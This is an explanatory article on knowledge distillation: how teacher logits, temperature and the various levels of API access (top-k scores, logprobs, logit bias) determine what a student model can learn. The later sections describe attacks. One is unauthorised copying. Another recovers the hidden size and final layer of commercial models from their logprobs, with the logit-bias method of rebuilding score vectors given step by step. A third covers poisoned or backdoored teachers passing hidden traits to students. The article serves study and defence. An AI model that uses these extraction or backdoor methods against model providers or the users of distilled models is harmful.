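# What a teacher model's output logits reveal, and how access to them enables attacks on distillation

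## Logits, probabilities and the levels of access to them

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models that behave much like large ones. The teacher may be an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes, or a language model, which writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both compute a score, called a logit, for every possible output before producing an answer. These scores give a student more information than the answers alone. Researchers have also used them to work out one layer of commercial models and to reconstruct prompts hidden from the user. A student can also pick up its teacher's faults, including deliberately planted ones. Companies that sell access to models therefore have to decide how much of the scores to return with each answer.

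### From logits to probabilities

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes a language model as softmax(W·g(p)). The network g maps the prompt p to a vector of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden size. Multiplying that vector by the matrix W gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. For example, the LLaMA models cited in the paper have 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192. The final layer of an image classifier similarly produces one logit per class.

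A logit can be any real number and means little by itself. The softmax function compares each one with all the others and turns the whole vector into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of output i, the sum runs over all outputs, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Take four possible outputs with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 65.7, gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. At T = 2 the logits are first halved to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08.

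Entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is 0.86 bits at T = 1 and 1.60 bits at T = 2. The maximum for four outputs is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. A single label puts probability 1 on the right answer and 0 on the rest, so its entropy is zero. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that "soft targets" (the teacher's probabilities) with high entropy give a student much more information per training example than labels do.

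The figures for T = 2 come from the same four logits as those for T = 1, so raising the temperature adds nothing to what the teacher reveals. It only changes how much the small probabilities count in training. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 these may be reversed. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s, but they are so small that they have almost no effect on the loss. At T = 5, the probabilities of the same two classes are about 0.06 and 0.02 times that of the top class, large enough for the student to learn from.

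Commercial models sit behind an API, the interface through which customers send prompts and get answers. Where an API reports scores at all, it usually reports logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities. At T = 1,

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the last term is the same for every token. It cancels when one logprob is subtracted from another, so log p_i − log p_k = z_i − z_k. In the example the logprobs are −0.19, −2.19, −3.19 and −4.19, with the same gaps between them as the logits. All that is missing is a constant added to the whole vector: logits of 14, 12, 11 and 10 would have given identical probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, deal with this by subtracting the average logprob from each entry, which returns the logits shifted to a mean of zero (2.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75 here). Nazir, Finlayson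 and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, subtract the logprob of one reference token to the same end. For training a student the lost constant is irrelevant, because the student's own softmax ignores it too.

### Training on probabilities and training on text

Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each position in a text, either all of them or only the largest. Text distillation trains it on the tokens the teacher produced, without their probabilities. The usual loss in logit distillation is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

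KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

The KL divergence between teacher and student is zero only when their distributions are identical. Suppose a student gives the right answer a probability of 0.83, as the teacher does at T = 1, but swaps the teacher's probabilities for two wrong answers, 0.11 and 0.02. A loss computed only from the correct label is 0.27 bits for both models, so it doesn't reflect the swap. The KL divergence between them is 0.28 bits, all of it from the wrong answers.

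Developers often have correct answers to train on as well. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, give the combined loss in its common form:

L = (1−α)·L_SFT + α·KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_SFT is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, minus the log of the probability that the student gives to the correct next token. The KL term and L_SFT are both averaged over the positions in the answer, and α, 0.5 by default, sets the balance between them. If the temperature T is above 1, the KL term must also be multiplied by T², as in the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Hinton and his co-authors show that the term's gradient, the signal that adjusts the student, is (1/T)(q_i − p_i) for each student logit, where q is the student's softened probability and p is the teacher's. Softening also shrinks the difference q_i − p_i by roughly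 another factor of T, so the gradient falls roughly as 1/T². Without the correction, changing the temperature would also change the balance with L_SFT. At very high temperatures, the gradient becomes proportional to the difference between the two models' logits, once each set has been shifted to a mean of zero, so distillation amounts to fitting the student's logits to the teacher's by least squares.

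*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when only the teacher's text is available, the teacher's distribution is reduced to a 1 on the token it sampled and 0 elsewhere. The divergence then becomes an ordinary cross-entropy, and the student is fine-tuning on the teacher's writing. Text gives the student less information per token than logits do, but it can be used between any two models. Logit distillation, as Fang and colleagues point out, needs a teacher and student that split text into the same tokens, so that each score has a counterpart.

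Many authors call the two settings white-box and black-box distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, classifies access to token probabilities as white-box and access to text alone as black-box. Neither term describes an API that returns only some probabilities, though much of the dispute over protection is about such APIs.

### What each level of access withholds

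The levels of access range from everything the output layer computes to the text alone. The table uses the four-output example and assumes that the model picked the most likely token.

| Level of access | What the caller receives | What this level newly withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 4, 2, 1, 0 | Nothing about the scores |
| Full logprobs | −0.19, −2.19, −3.19, −4.19 | The constant shared by all logits |
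| Top-k output, here k = 2 | −0.19 and −2.19, with their tokens | How the remaining 0.06 divides among the other tokens |
| Logprob of the sampled token | −0.19, with its token | The runner-up and its score |
| Text only | The token | How likely the token was |

Access to full logits is mostly an assumption made for analysis. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned full logits, but they built attacks for that case and then adapted them to narrower access. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes the practical range of access with a single number, m, which is how many token probabilities a caller can see. It runs from 0, where the caller sees only text, to the size of the vocabulary. Common deployments return at most 20, and some providers return none.

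Top-k output withholds an amount that depends on a detail of the API. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, ask how far apart two distributions can be if both fit what the caller saw. They measure this by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of tokens. If the API returns true logprobs, the caller can add up the visible probabilities and knows exactly how much is hidden. In the example that is 0.06, and the caller's uncertainty can be no greater. If it returns only relative scores, the caller knows just that no hidden logit exceeds the smallest visible one, τ. The uncertainty is then

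U_K = (V−K)·exp(τ) / (Z_A + (V−K)·exp(τ))

where V is the size of the vocabulary, K the number of visible tokens and Z_A the sum of their exponentials. For the example it comes to 0.19.

Large vocabularies widen the gap. On a mathematics model with 0.6 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, Nie and colleagues found that the hidden probability averaged 0.18 at K = 20, while U_K averaged 0.91. Showing 100 tokens instead of 20 lowered U_K only to 0.81. For this model, hiding the normalising sum therefore protected the distribution far more than showing fewer tokens did. They tested small models, and larger ones may concentrate their probability differently.

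A student trained by KL divergence on top-k values, with zeros for everything else, learns inflated probabilities for the visible tokens, as *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proved. In the example, 0.83 and 0.11 would become 0.88 and 0.12. In the paper's experiments, students given 25 probabilities or fewer predicted text slightly worse than students trained without a teacher. Adding a "ghost" entry that holds the total hidden probability partly fixes the problem, and any caller can compute that total from true logprobs. Developers have the same problem with their own teachers, since they often keep only the top-k values to save disk space rather than for secrecy. The paper estimates that storing every probability for a trillion tokens of Llama 3 output would take 128 petabytes.

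A caller who receives only the sampled token's logprob learns how confident the model was in that token, but not how likely each alternative was. If the model in the example had sampled its second choice, the caller would know that the other tokens held 0.89 of the probability, but not how it was divided among them.

An API that returns only text hides the probabilities, but someone can estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token comes back. Likely tokens show up quickly, while one with a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about a million tries. Providers can also withhold part of the text. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that companies typically obscure the full chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer.

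One API setting, logit bias, can undo much of this ordering. It lets the caller add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to steer or constrain what a model writes, but it can also be used to measure the gaps between logits. In the example, the smallest number that makes the second token overtake the first is 2, which is the gap between their logits. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) turned this into a search that recovers the probability of every token from an API that returns only the most likely one. They therefore count text with logit bias as a separate level of access from text alone.

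The order of the table also doesn't predict how much skill a student will gain. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and tried to pass the gain to copies of the original model. Top-k scores transferred 12% of the gain, full logits 56%, and the teacher's written solutions 96%. The students trained on logits saw the teacher's scores only along fixed prompts, while the others trained on whole chains of reasoning, so the result doesn't show that text carries more information than logits. In this experiment, whether the teacher was processing a fixed prompt or writing out a solution mattered more than how detailed the record of its outputs was.

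### Information beyond the label

A way to put a number on what logits add is conditional mutual information. Let X be the input, Y the correct label or next token, and Z the teacher's logits. Then

I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Z,Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who knows the label, and H(X|Z,Y) is what remains once they see the logits too. In words, it is how much the logits tell about the input beyond what the label already tells.

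Suppose that four equally likely prompts have the same correct next token. Someone who knows that token still has 2 bits of uncertainty about which prompt the teacher received. If each prompt produces a different logit vector, Z identifies the prompt and I(X;Z|Y) is 2 bits. If the prompts fall into two pairs, with one vector for each pair, I(X;Z|Y) is 1 bit. If Z is only the correct label, it repeats Y, so H(X|Z,Y) equals H(X|Y) and I(X;Z|Y) is zero. A teacher that returns only its own top choice still reveals something about the prompt whenever that choice is wrong, because its mistakes depend on the input.

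Real logits carry this extra information. Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the KL divergence between the two distributions could fall to nearly zero, since it gives most weight to likely tokens. But the probabilities still differed in their individual bits, and those of unlikely tokens still held information about the original word.

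Training can also remove information from the logits. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) studied classifiers trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the others. Their logits retained less information about individual training examples, and the classifiers made poor teachers. In the limiting case with two classes, the logits retain only one bit, which is no more information than the labels provide.

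*Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) trained image classifiers to increase I(X;Z|Y) and so become better teachers, while Fang and colleagues try to reduce it to protect a model from copying. It is an imperfect guide for both purposes. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves it unchanged but gives the student very different targets, and a logit vector could in principle identify its prompt perfectly while teaching the student nothing useful. It is also intractable to compute for language models, so Fang and colleagues work with the gradients that the logits induce in a stand-in student.

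### Two directions of attack

Attacks on distillation differ in whom they harm. In one kind, someone takes from a teacher without permission. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "adversarial distillation" and contrasts it with authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. It worries that copiers may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. The collection methods it lists all work on text, so none of them depends on logits. An outsider can also use logits to recover parts of the model itself, the operator's hidden prompt and traces of the training data, without training a student.

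A teacher can also harm its students. A poisoned teacher is one that someone has given a bias or a backdoor (a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) in the hope that it will pass to the students. Harm can also occur unintentionally through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait, so inspecting the data may not reveal the problem.

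A model's owner can use this second route as a defence against the first. Fang and colleagues alter a teacher's logits so that its answers stay about as accurate but students trained on the logits do worse, sometimes worse than students trained without a teacher. This defence may not hold against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about it and changes method to get round it. Such an attacker could discard the altered logits and train on the teacher's text instead.

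## Training a student on a teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to reduce the compute needed to run large models. In 2006, Rich Caruana and two co-authors trained one small model to reproduce the logits of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The small model retained most of the ensemble's performance. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues generalised the method by training on softened probabilities.

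They expected this to work because the small probabilities show which wrong answers resemble the right one, as with the handwritten 2s described earlier. They wrote that a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

### How a soft label adjusts the student

The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

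C = −Σ_j p_j log q_j

It differs from the KL divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so both have the same gradient. If z_j are the student's logits, then log q_j = z_j/T − log Σ_k exp(z_k/T). A small change in z_i affects the first term only when j = i, and it affects the second term in proportion to q_i. Hence

∂log q_j/∂z_i = (1/T)(δ_ij − q_i)

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same output and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by −p_j and adding up over all outputs gives

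∂C/∂z_i = (1/T)(q_i Σ_j p_j − p_i)

A complete set of probabilities sums to one, so the gradient reduces to the (1/T)(q_i − p_i) given earlier. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a logit rises when the student's probability is below the teacher's and falls when it is above.

The high-temperature limit follows from the approximation exp(x) ≈ 1 + x for small x. Let v_i be the teacher's logits and N the number of outputs, and shift both sets of logits to a mean of zero. When T is large compared with the logits, q_i is about (1 + z_i/T)/N and p_i is about (1 + v_i/T)/N. The ones cancel, and

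∂C/∂z_i ≈ (z_i − v_i)/(NT²)

Apart from the constant 1/(NT²), this is the gradient of ½(z_i − v_i)², so Caruana's method is distillation at a very high temperature.

The table shows the gradients for a teacher with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 and an untrained student that gives all four outputs a probability of 0.25. The last two columns leave out the factor 1/T² so that the numbers are comparable.

| Teacher's logit | Correct label only | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 20 | High-temperature limit |
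|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.75 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The correct label lowers all three wrong outputs equally. Soft labels at T = 1 lower the runner-up less than the others, and at T = 20 they raise it slightly. The higher temperature also gives the lowest logit much more influence. Hinton and his co-authors were unsure whether that helps. Very low logits hardly affect the teacher's training loss, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also hold useful knowledge. In their experiments, the effect depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better, which suggests that a very small student does best when it ignores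 the lowest logits.

### Learning from few examples or none

Those experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The teacher was a large network trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network trained only on labels made 146 errors. When the smaller network also had to match the teacher's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74 errors, although its own training set contained no shifted images. The comparison somewhat favours distillation, because the network with 146 errors had no regularisation (measures that keep a model from memorising its training data), and a form of regularisation other than distillation might also have removed some of its errors.

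In a second, stronger test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could learn about 3s only from the probability that the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits. It made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on 3s, so it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 3s. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for 3, a constant added to the logit for that class on every image, was too low. Raising this bias by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, with only 14 on 3s. The student then recognised 98.6% of the 3s but made 22 more errors on other digits.

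The 98.6% is slightly optimistic because 3.5 was chosen to give the best result on the test set. But a single constant can't describe the shape of a digit, so the student must have learned the shape from the teacher's small probabilities. A student trained only on images of 7s and 8s also learned to tell all ten digits apart. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong at first, but lowering the biases for those two digits by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2%.

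Hinton's team used a speech model to test how much training data soft labels can replace. The model was a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model in Android voice search, with 85 million parameters, and it assigned short frames of sound to one of 14,000 classes. Trained on about 2,000 hours of speech, or 700 million examples, it classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. With 3% of the examples and ordinary labels, its accuracy reached 44.5% and then fell sharply as it overfitted, so the team stopped training at that point. With the same 3% and soft labels, it reached 57.0% and needed no early stopping. Soft labels recovered 87% of the accuracy lost by discarding the other 97% of the data.

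The teacher had trained on the full dataset, and its probabilities passed on some of what it had learned from the examples the student lacked. Probabilities could likewise reduce the number of queries needed by someone who pays for each query to another company's model. The benefit isn't guaranteed with language models. When Fang and colleagues trained student models on a teacher's logits as well as the correct answers in school mathematics, the Qwen students improved, but the results for the Llama students were mixed.

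### Keeping only part of the distribution

*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that if a teacher's outputs are saved in advance, the teacher doesn't have to run during training. Saving only the top-k values makes the record much smaller. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) truncates the teacher's logits this way but not the student's, because the training program computes the student's logits as needed and doesn't save them.

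The general form of the gradient, q_i Σ_j p_j − p_i at T = 1, shows why this truncation gives the student the inflated probabilities described earlier. Suppose a teacher gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a developer keeps the first two and sets the others to zero, so that Σ_j p_j is 0.7. If the student already matches the teacher exactly, the gradient on its first logit is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.12, and the gradients on the other three are −0.09, 0.14 and 0.07. Training therefore pushes the student away from the teacher, and the gradient is zero only when the student's probabilities are 0.57, 0.43, 0 and 0. Rescaling the two visible values to sum to one before training gives the same result.

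Anshumann and colleagues proved that the k largest probabilities are the best ones to keep at any single position, because rescaling them gives the smallest total error. But the target is always too high for likely tokens and too low for unlikely ones, so more data doesn't average the errors out.

Their solution, Random Sampling Knowledge Distillation, draws tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and uses each token's share of the draws as its target. With two draws, a sample might contain the first and third tokens and give each a target of 0.5. These targets are further from the teacher's probabilities than those built from the top two tokens. Over many samples, however, the first token has a target of 1 in the 16% of samples where it is drawn twice, and 0.5 in the 48% where it is drawn once. Its average target is therefore 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, which matches the teacher's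 probability.

| Teacher's probability | Top two, rescaled | One sample of two draws | Average over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The gradient is the difference between the student's probability and the target probability, so if the targets are correct on average, the gradient is too. Each sample is noisy, but training averages over billions of positions.

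The researchers compared the methods on students with 300 million parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. Without a teacher, a student's prediction loss was 2.81 (lower is better). Training on only the teacher's 12 most likely tokens raised it to 2.87, while training on about 12 sampled tokens lowered it to 2.75, the same as the full distribution. The angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from the full distribution was 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and still 30 degrees for the top 300, but 4 degrees for 12 sampled tokens. Sampling also left the student better calibrated. Its calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, was 0.8%, compared with 4.7% for the top 12 tokens.

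The student still learned some skill from the biased targets. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and 3-billion-parameter students, the student trained on the teacher's 12 most probable tokens predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher (a loss of 2.50 against 2.37), but scored higher on a set of language-understanding tests (56.6 against 55.6). The students trained on 12 sampled tokens and on the full distribution both scored 57.5 on those tests.

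A simpler fix is to assign the missing probability to the token that comes next in the training text. In the smaller experiment, with the top 20 tokens, this achieved 73% of full distillation's improvement in loss. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the vocabulary left the student worse off than having no teacher. Commercial APIs show at most about 20 tokens, so the first result suggests that this cap hinders a copier less than the poor performance of raw top-k training implies. However, the copier would still need the teacher's probabilities along a text whose correct continuation is known, and an API may return them only for text that the model itself writes.

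A copier who receives only text could build the same targets by repeating each prompt at temperature 1 and counting the tokens. This would be expensive at the 50 draws per position that Anshumann and colleagues use, because it would take so many requests. Ordinary text distillation is cheaper because it uses only one draw per position, but its targets are noisier.

Random sampling saves disk space for a developer with direct access to the teacher. With 50 draws, each target probability is a multiple of 1/50 and fits in seven bits. The token's number needs another 17 bits, so each token takes three bytes. Storing twelve tokens per position takes 36 bytes, or about 36 terabytes for a trillion positions, compared with 128 petabytes for full distributions.

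Stored probabilities are only valid for the context in which the teacher computed them. In an early version of their pipeline, the researchers shuffled documents differently for teacher and student, so the text before a given token often differed. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the student then got only 79% of the benefit of running the teacher alongside it. Aligning the sequences removed the loss. The training text also matters. A 300-million-parameter student learned almost nothing extra from Llama 3 on a collection of educational web pages until the team trained the teacher on those pages. An outsider who can only query a model may not be able to train it this way.

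Google DeepMind has used a related method to train Gemma models. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the basic loss, the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps 256 logits per token, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities, from a vocabulary of about 262,000. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. All Gemma 3 models were distilled, the smallest on 2 trillion tokens and the largest on 14 trillion. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes that generation's pre-training as similar.

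The method described for Gemma 3 differs in one detail from that of Anshumann and colleagues. It appears to use the teacher's own probabilities, rescaled over the sampled tokens, rather than each token's share of the draws. This leaves some bias. In the example with two draws, the first token's average target would be 0.47 instead of 0.40, and the fourth token's would be 0.05 instead of 0.10. With 256 samples, the tokens drawn will usually hold nearly all the probability, so the bias should be small.

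Another option is to rescale the student's probabilities over the kept tokens as well. As *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* points out, the loss then needs only the student's logits for those tokens, which saves computation. The targets for the kept tokens are no longer inflated, because the loss compares only their relative sizes. But the loss doesn't limit how much probability the student gives to other tokens.

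### Robustness in the lower-ranked logits

Prediction loss is one measure of what the lower-ranked outputs contribute. A study of image classifiers looked at another measure, robustness to adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels very slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Developers can make a model more robust by adding attacked images to its training set, but it then does worse on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a standard network correctly classified 94.5% of ordinary test images and none of the attacked ones. After adversarial training, the same kind of network correctly classified 74.0% of ordinary images and 41.5% of attacked ones.

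Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, used the robust network as a teacher for a student with the same architecture. The student learned to match the teacher's logits on ordinary images only, but it classified 30.4% of attacked images correctly.

The researchers then kept the largest logits for each image and shuffled the others among the remaining classes. Keeping the top three preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, but the top seven were needed to come within 1% of the full effect. Robustness fell gradually as fewer logits were kept, and with only the top logit intact, the student still classified 13.3% of attacked images correctly. Replacing the lower logits with their average instead of shuffling them gave similar results. The damage therefore came mainly from losing information about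 the lower-ranked classes rather than from adding false information.

The 13.3% depended on the teacher misclassifying about a fifth of the training images. When the researchers swapped the logits on those images so that the correct class had the highest logit, the student's accuracy on ordinary images rose to 92.1% and its accuracy on attacked images fell to 0.1%. When the teacher's top choice is wrong, it adds information that the label lacks, because it shows which other class the image resembles.

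They also trained a student on the robust teacher's logit values, rearranged to follow the standard network's order of classes. That student classified no attacked images correctly, so it mattered which wrong class got which score, as well as how the logits were spread overall. Networks that had trained for longer remained robust but couldn't pass their robustness on to a student. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the gap between the top two logits had grown too large on the training images.

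These results show that a useful property can depend on outputs the teacher ranks well below its answer. The experiments used small images, though, and a class ranked seventh of ten isn't comparable to a token ranked seventh of 150,000. Unwanted traits can also pass to a student through low-ranked outputs.

### When the tokenisers differ

Teacher and student image classifiers can easily share a fixed list of classes, but language models from different developers usually have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) names two problems this creates for logit distillation, vocabulary mismatch and segmentation mismatch. Vocabulary mismatch means the teacher gives probability to tokens that don't exist for the student. Segmentation mismatch means the models divide the same text at different points.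 If one splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful" and the other splits it into "unhelp" and "ful", one predicts its second token after "un" and the other after "unhelp", so those predictions can't be compared.

Even models from the same family may need a small adjustment. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has 262,208 outputs, 64 more than the 1-billion-parameter version. Of the extra 64, 63 correspond to no token and one is a placeholder for images. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) rescales the teacher's probabilities over the shared vocabulary and rejects any training text with a token outside it.

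*TokAlign* (2025) deals with larger differences by changing the student. It gives the student the teacher's vocabulary by matching each token in one model with its nearest equivalent in the other, which allows ordinary logit distillation between models from different families. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 teacher, Pythia students trained on its probabilities did up to 4.4% better than students trained on its text. After such training, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model performed about as well as an unmodified one with 7 billion. Nie and colleagues found that written solutions worked better than logits in mathematics, so the better choice depends on the task and the training method.

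Most of the newer methods keep the student's vocabulary and translate the teacher's probabilities. The byte-prefix method finds "sync points", where both models start a new token at the same byte of text. At each one, it assigns every teacher token to the longest student token that the teacher token starts with. Suppose the teacher gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "they" 0.2 and "theory" 0.1, and the student has tokens for "the" and "they" but no longer token that starts "theory". The student would have to begin "theory" with "the", so the method adds the 0.1 to "the", making the student's targets 0.6 for "the" and 0.2 for "they". Positions between sync points get no such target.

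Matching only tokens with identical spellings is simpler but can discard important ones. If "25" is one token for the teacher but two for the student, it has no exact match. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods suppressed tokens that mattered for the task but lay outside the shared vocabulary. Its method connects the two vocabularies through a table of weights. Rules about how the tokens are spelled set the initial weights, and training can refine them. The method had the highest average accuracy of those compared in all four teacher-student pairs, with students from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Adding a second teacher with complementary strengths gained another 1.30 points.

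Other methods differ mainly in where they compare the two models' predictions. *SimCT* (2026) converts both models' predictions to a common set of units, and *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) compares them at the level of bytes, which every tokeniser can represent. *ACTD* (2026) aligns both the vocabularies and the sequences, then combines a loss on matched "anchors" with a weaker constraint on the rest. SimCT, the byte-prefix method and *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) all work with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

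A different tokeniser therefore makes logit distillation harder but no longer reliably prevents it. Someone copying a model could use its probabilities to train a student from another family if the API returns them for enough tokens. If the API returns only the top-k tokens, the translation between tokenisers can use only those, and any bias caused by the missing tokens carries over into the result.

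## Recovering the final layer of commercial models in 2024

A model's logits also contain information about the network that computed them. Earlier methods of extracting a network's parameters had worked only on small networks under unrealistic conditions, and most researchers thought they would not work on commercial models. In early 2024, two teams independently showed that ordinary customers could work out the width of OpenAI's models from the scores its API returned. Carlini and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, also recovered the last layer of two models. Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, focused more on what outsiders could check about a provider this way.

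### Reading the hidden size from the outputs

A language model's logits are W·g(p), so every logit vector is a weighted sum of the columns of W, with the weights given by the hidden vector g(p). W has only h columns, where h is the hidden size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logit vectors therefore all lie in an h-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space.

Suppose a toy model has five tokens, A to E, and a hidden size of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). If a prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 2), the logit of C is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The table gives the logits for four prompts.

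| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | −8 | −6 |

An outsider sees only the last five columns. The third output is the second minus the first, and the fourth is the sum of the first two. Every further output will be a combination of the first two as well. The number of independent outputs is the rank of the table, which here equals the hidden size. To find the hidden size, the outsider needs more outputs than that number, because the outputs from the first two prompts alone would look the same if the hidden size were 3 or 4.

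The usual way to find the rank is singular value decomposition. It produces numbers called singular values, listed from largest to smallest, that measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. For the four outputs above, they are 16.5, 5.4, 0 and 0, so the hidden size is 2. Rounding in real models makes the later singular values tiny instead of zero, so Carlini's team looked for the largest ratio between one value and the next. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with each new query until it reached 2,048.

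If an API returns logprobs, the caller first subtracts each row's average, because the missing constant could otherwise add a spurious dimension. Each row of toy logits already averages zero, so this would recover the table's rows exactly.

The same outputs reveal most of W. A matrix with the first two outputs as its columns equals W·G, where the columns of G are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The outsider knows this product but not G, and more queries won't help. Doubling every entry of W and halving every hidden vector would give the same logits, as would any other invertible transformation of W that the hidden vectors undo. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone can never determine W exactly for a standard transformer, the type of network used in nearly all large language models. In theory an attacker could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which would leave about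 h²/2 unknown numbers instead of h², but the team had no efficient way to do this.

The researchers tested the method on six open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768 but appeared to be 757. At the model's normal precision, its hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions. Variation in the other 11 is very small and appears only when the model runs at higher precision. To measure the error in W, the researchers chose the G that gave the best fit to the true matrix and took the root-mean-square difference. The error ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

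A model's outputs can show how it normalises its hidden vector before the last layer. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes a dimension, and then usually adds a fixed bias that hides the missing dimension. Subtracting the average output over many prompts cancels the bias, so the measured rank falls by one. RMSNorm, the main alternative, doesn't subtract the entries' average, so the rank stays the same. The researchers saw the drop in two OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

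### Rebuilding full vectors from five logprobs

These attacks need the logits of many tokens, but commercial APIs returned only a few. OpenAI's API returned the five highest logprobs and let callers use logit bias to add up to 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Together, these two features let an attacker recover the logits they needed.

The caller first notes the most likely token, R, and then adds a large bias B to four other tokens so that they join R in the top five. The bias changes the softmax's normalising sum, but the sum still cancels in the gap between two logprobs:

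z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

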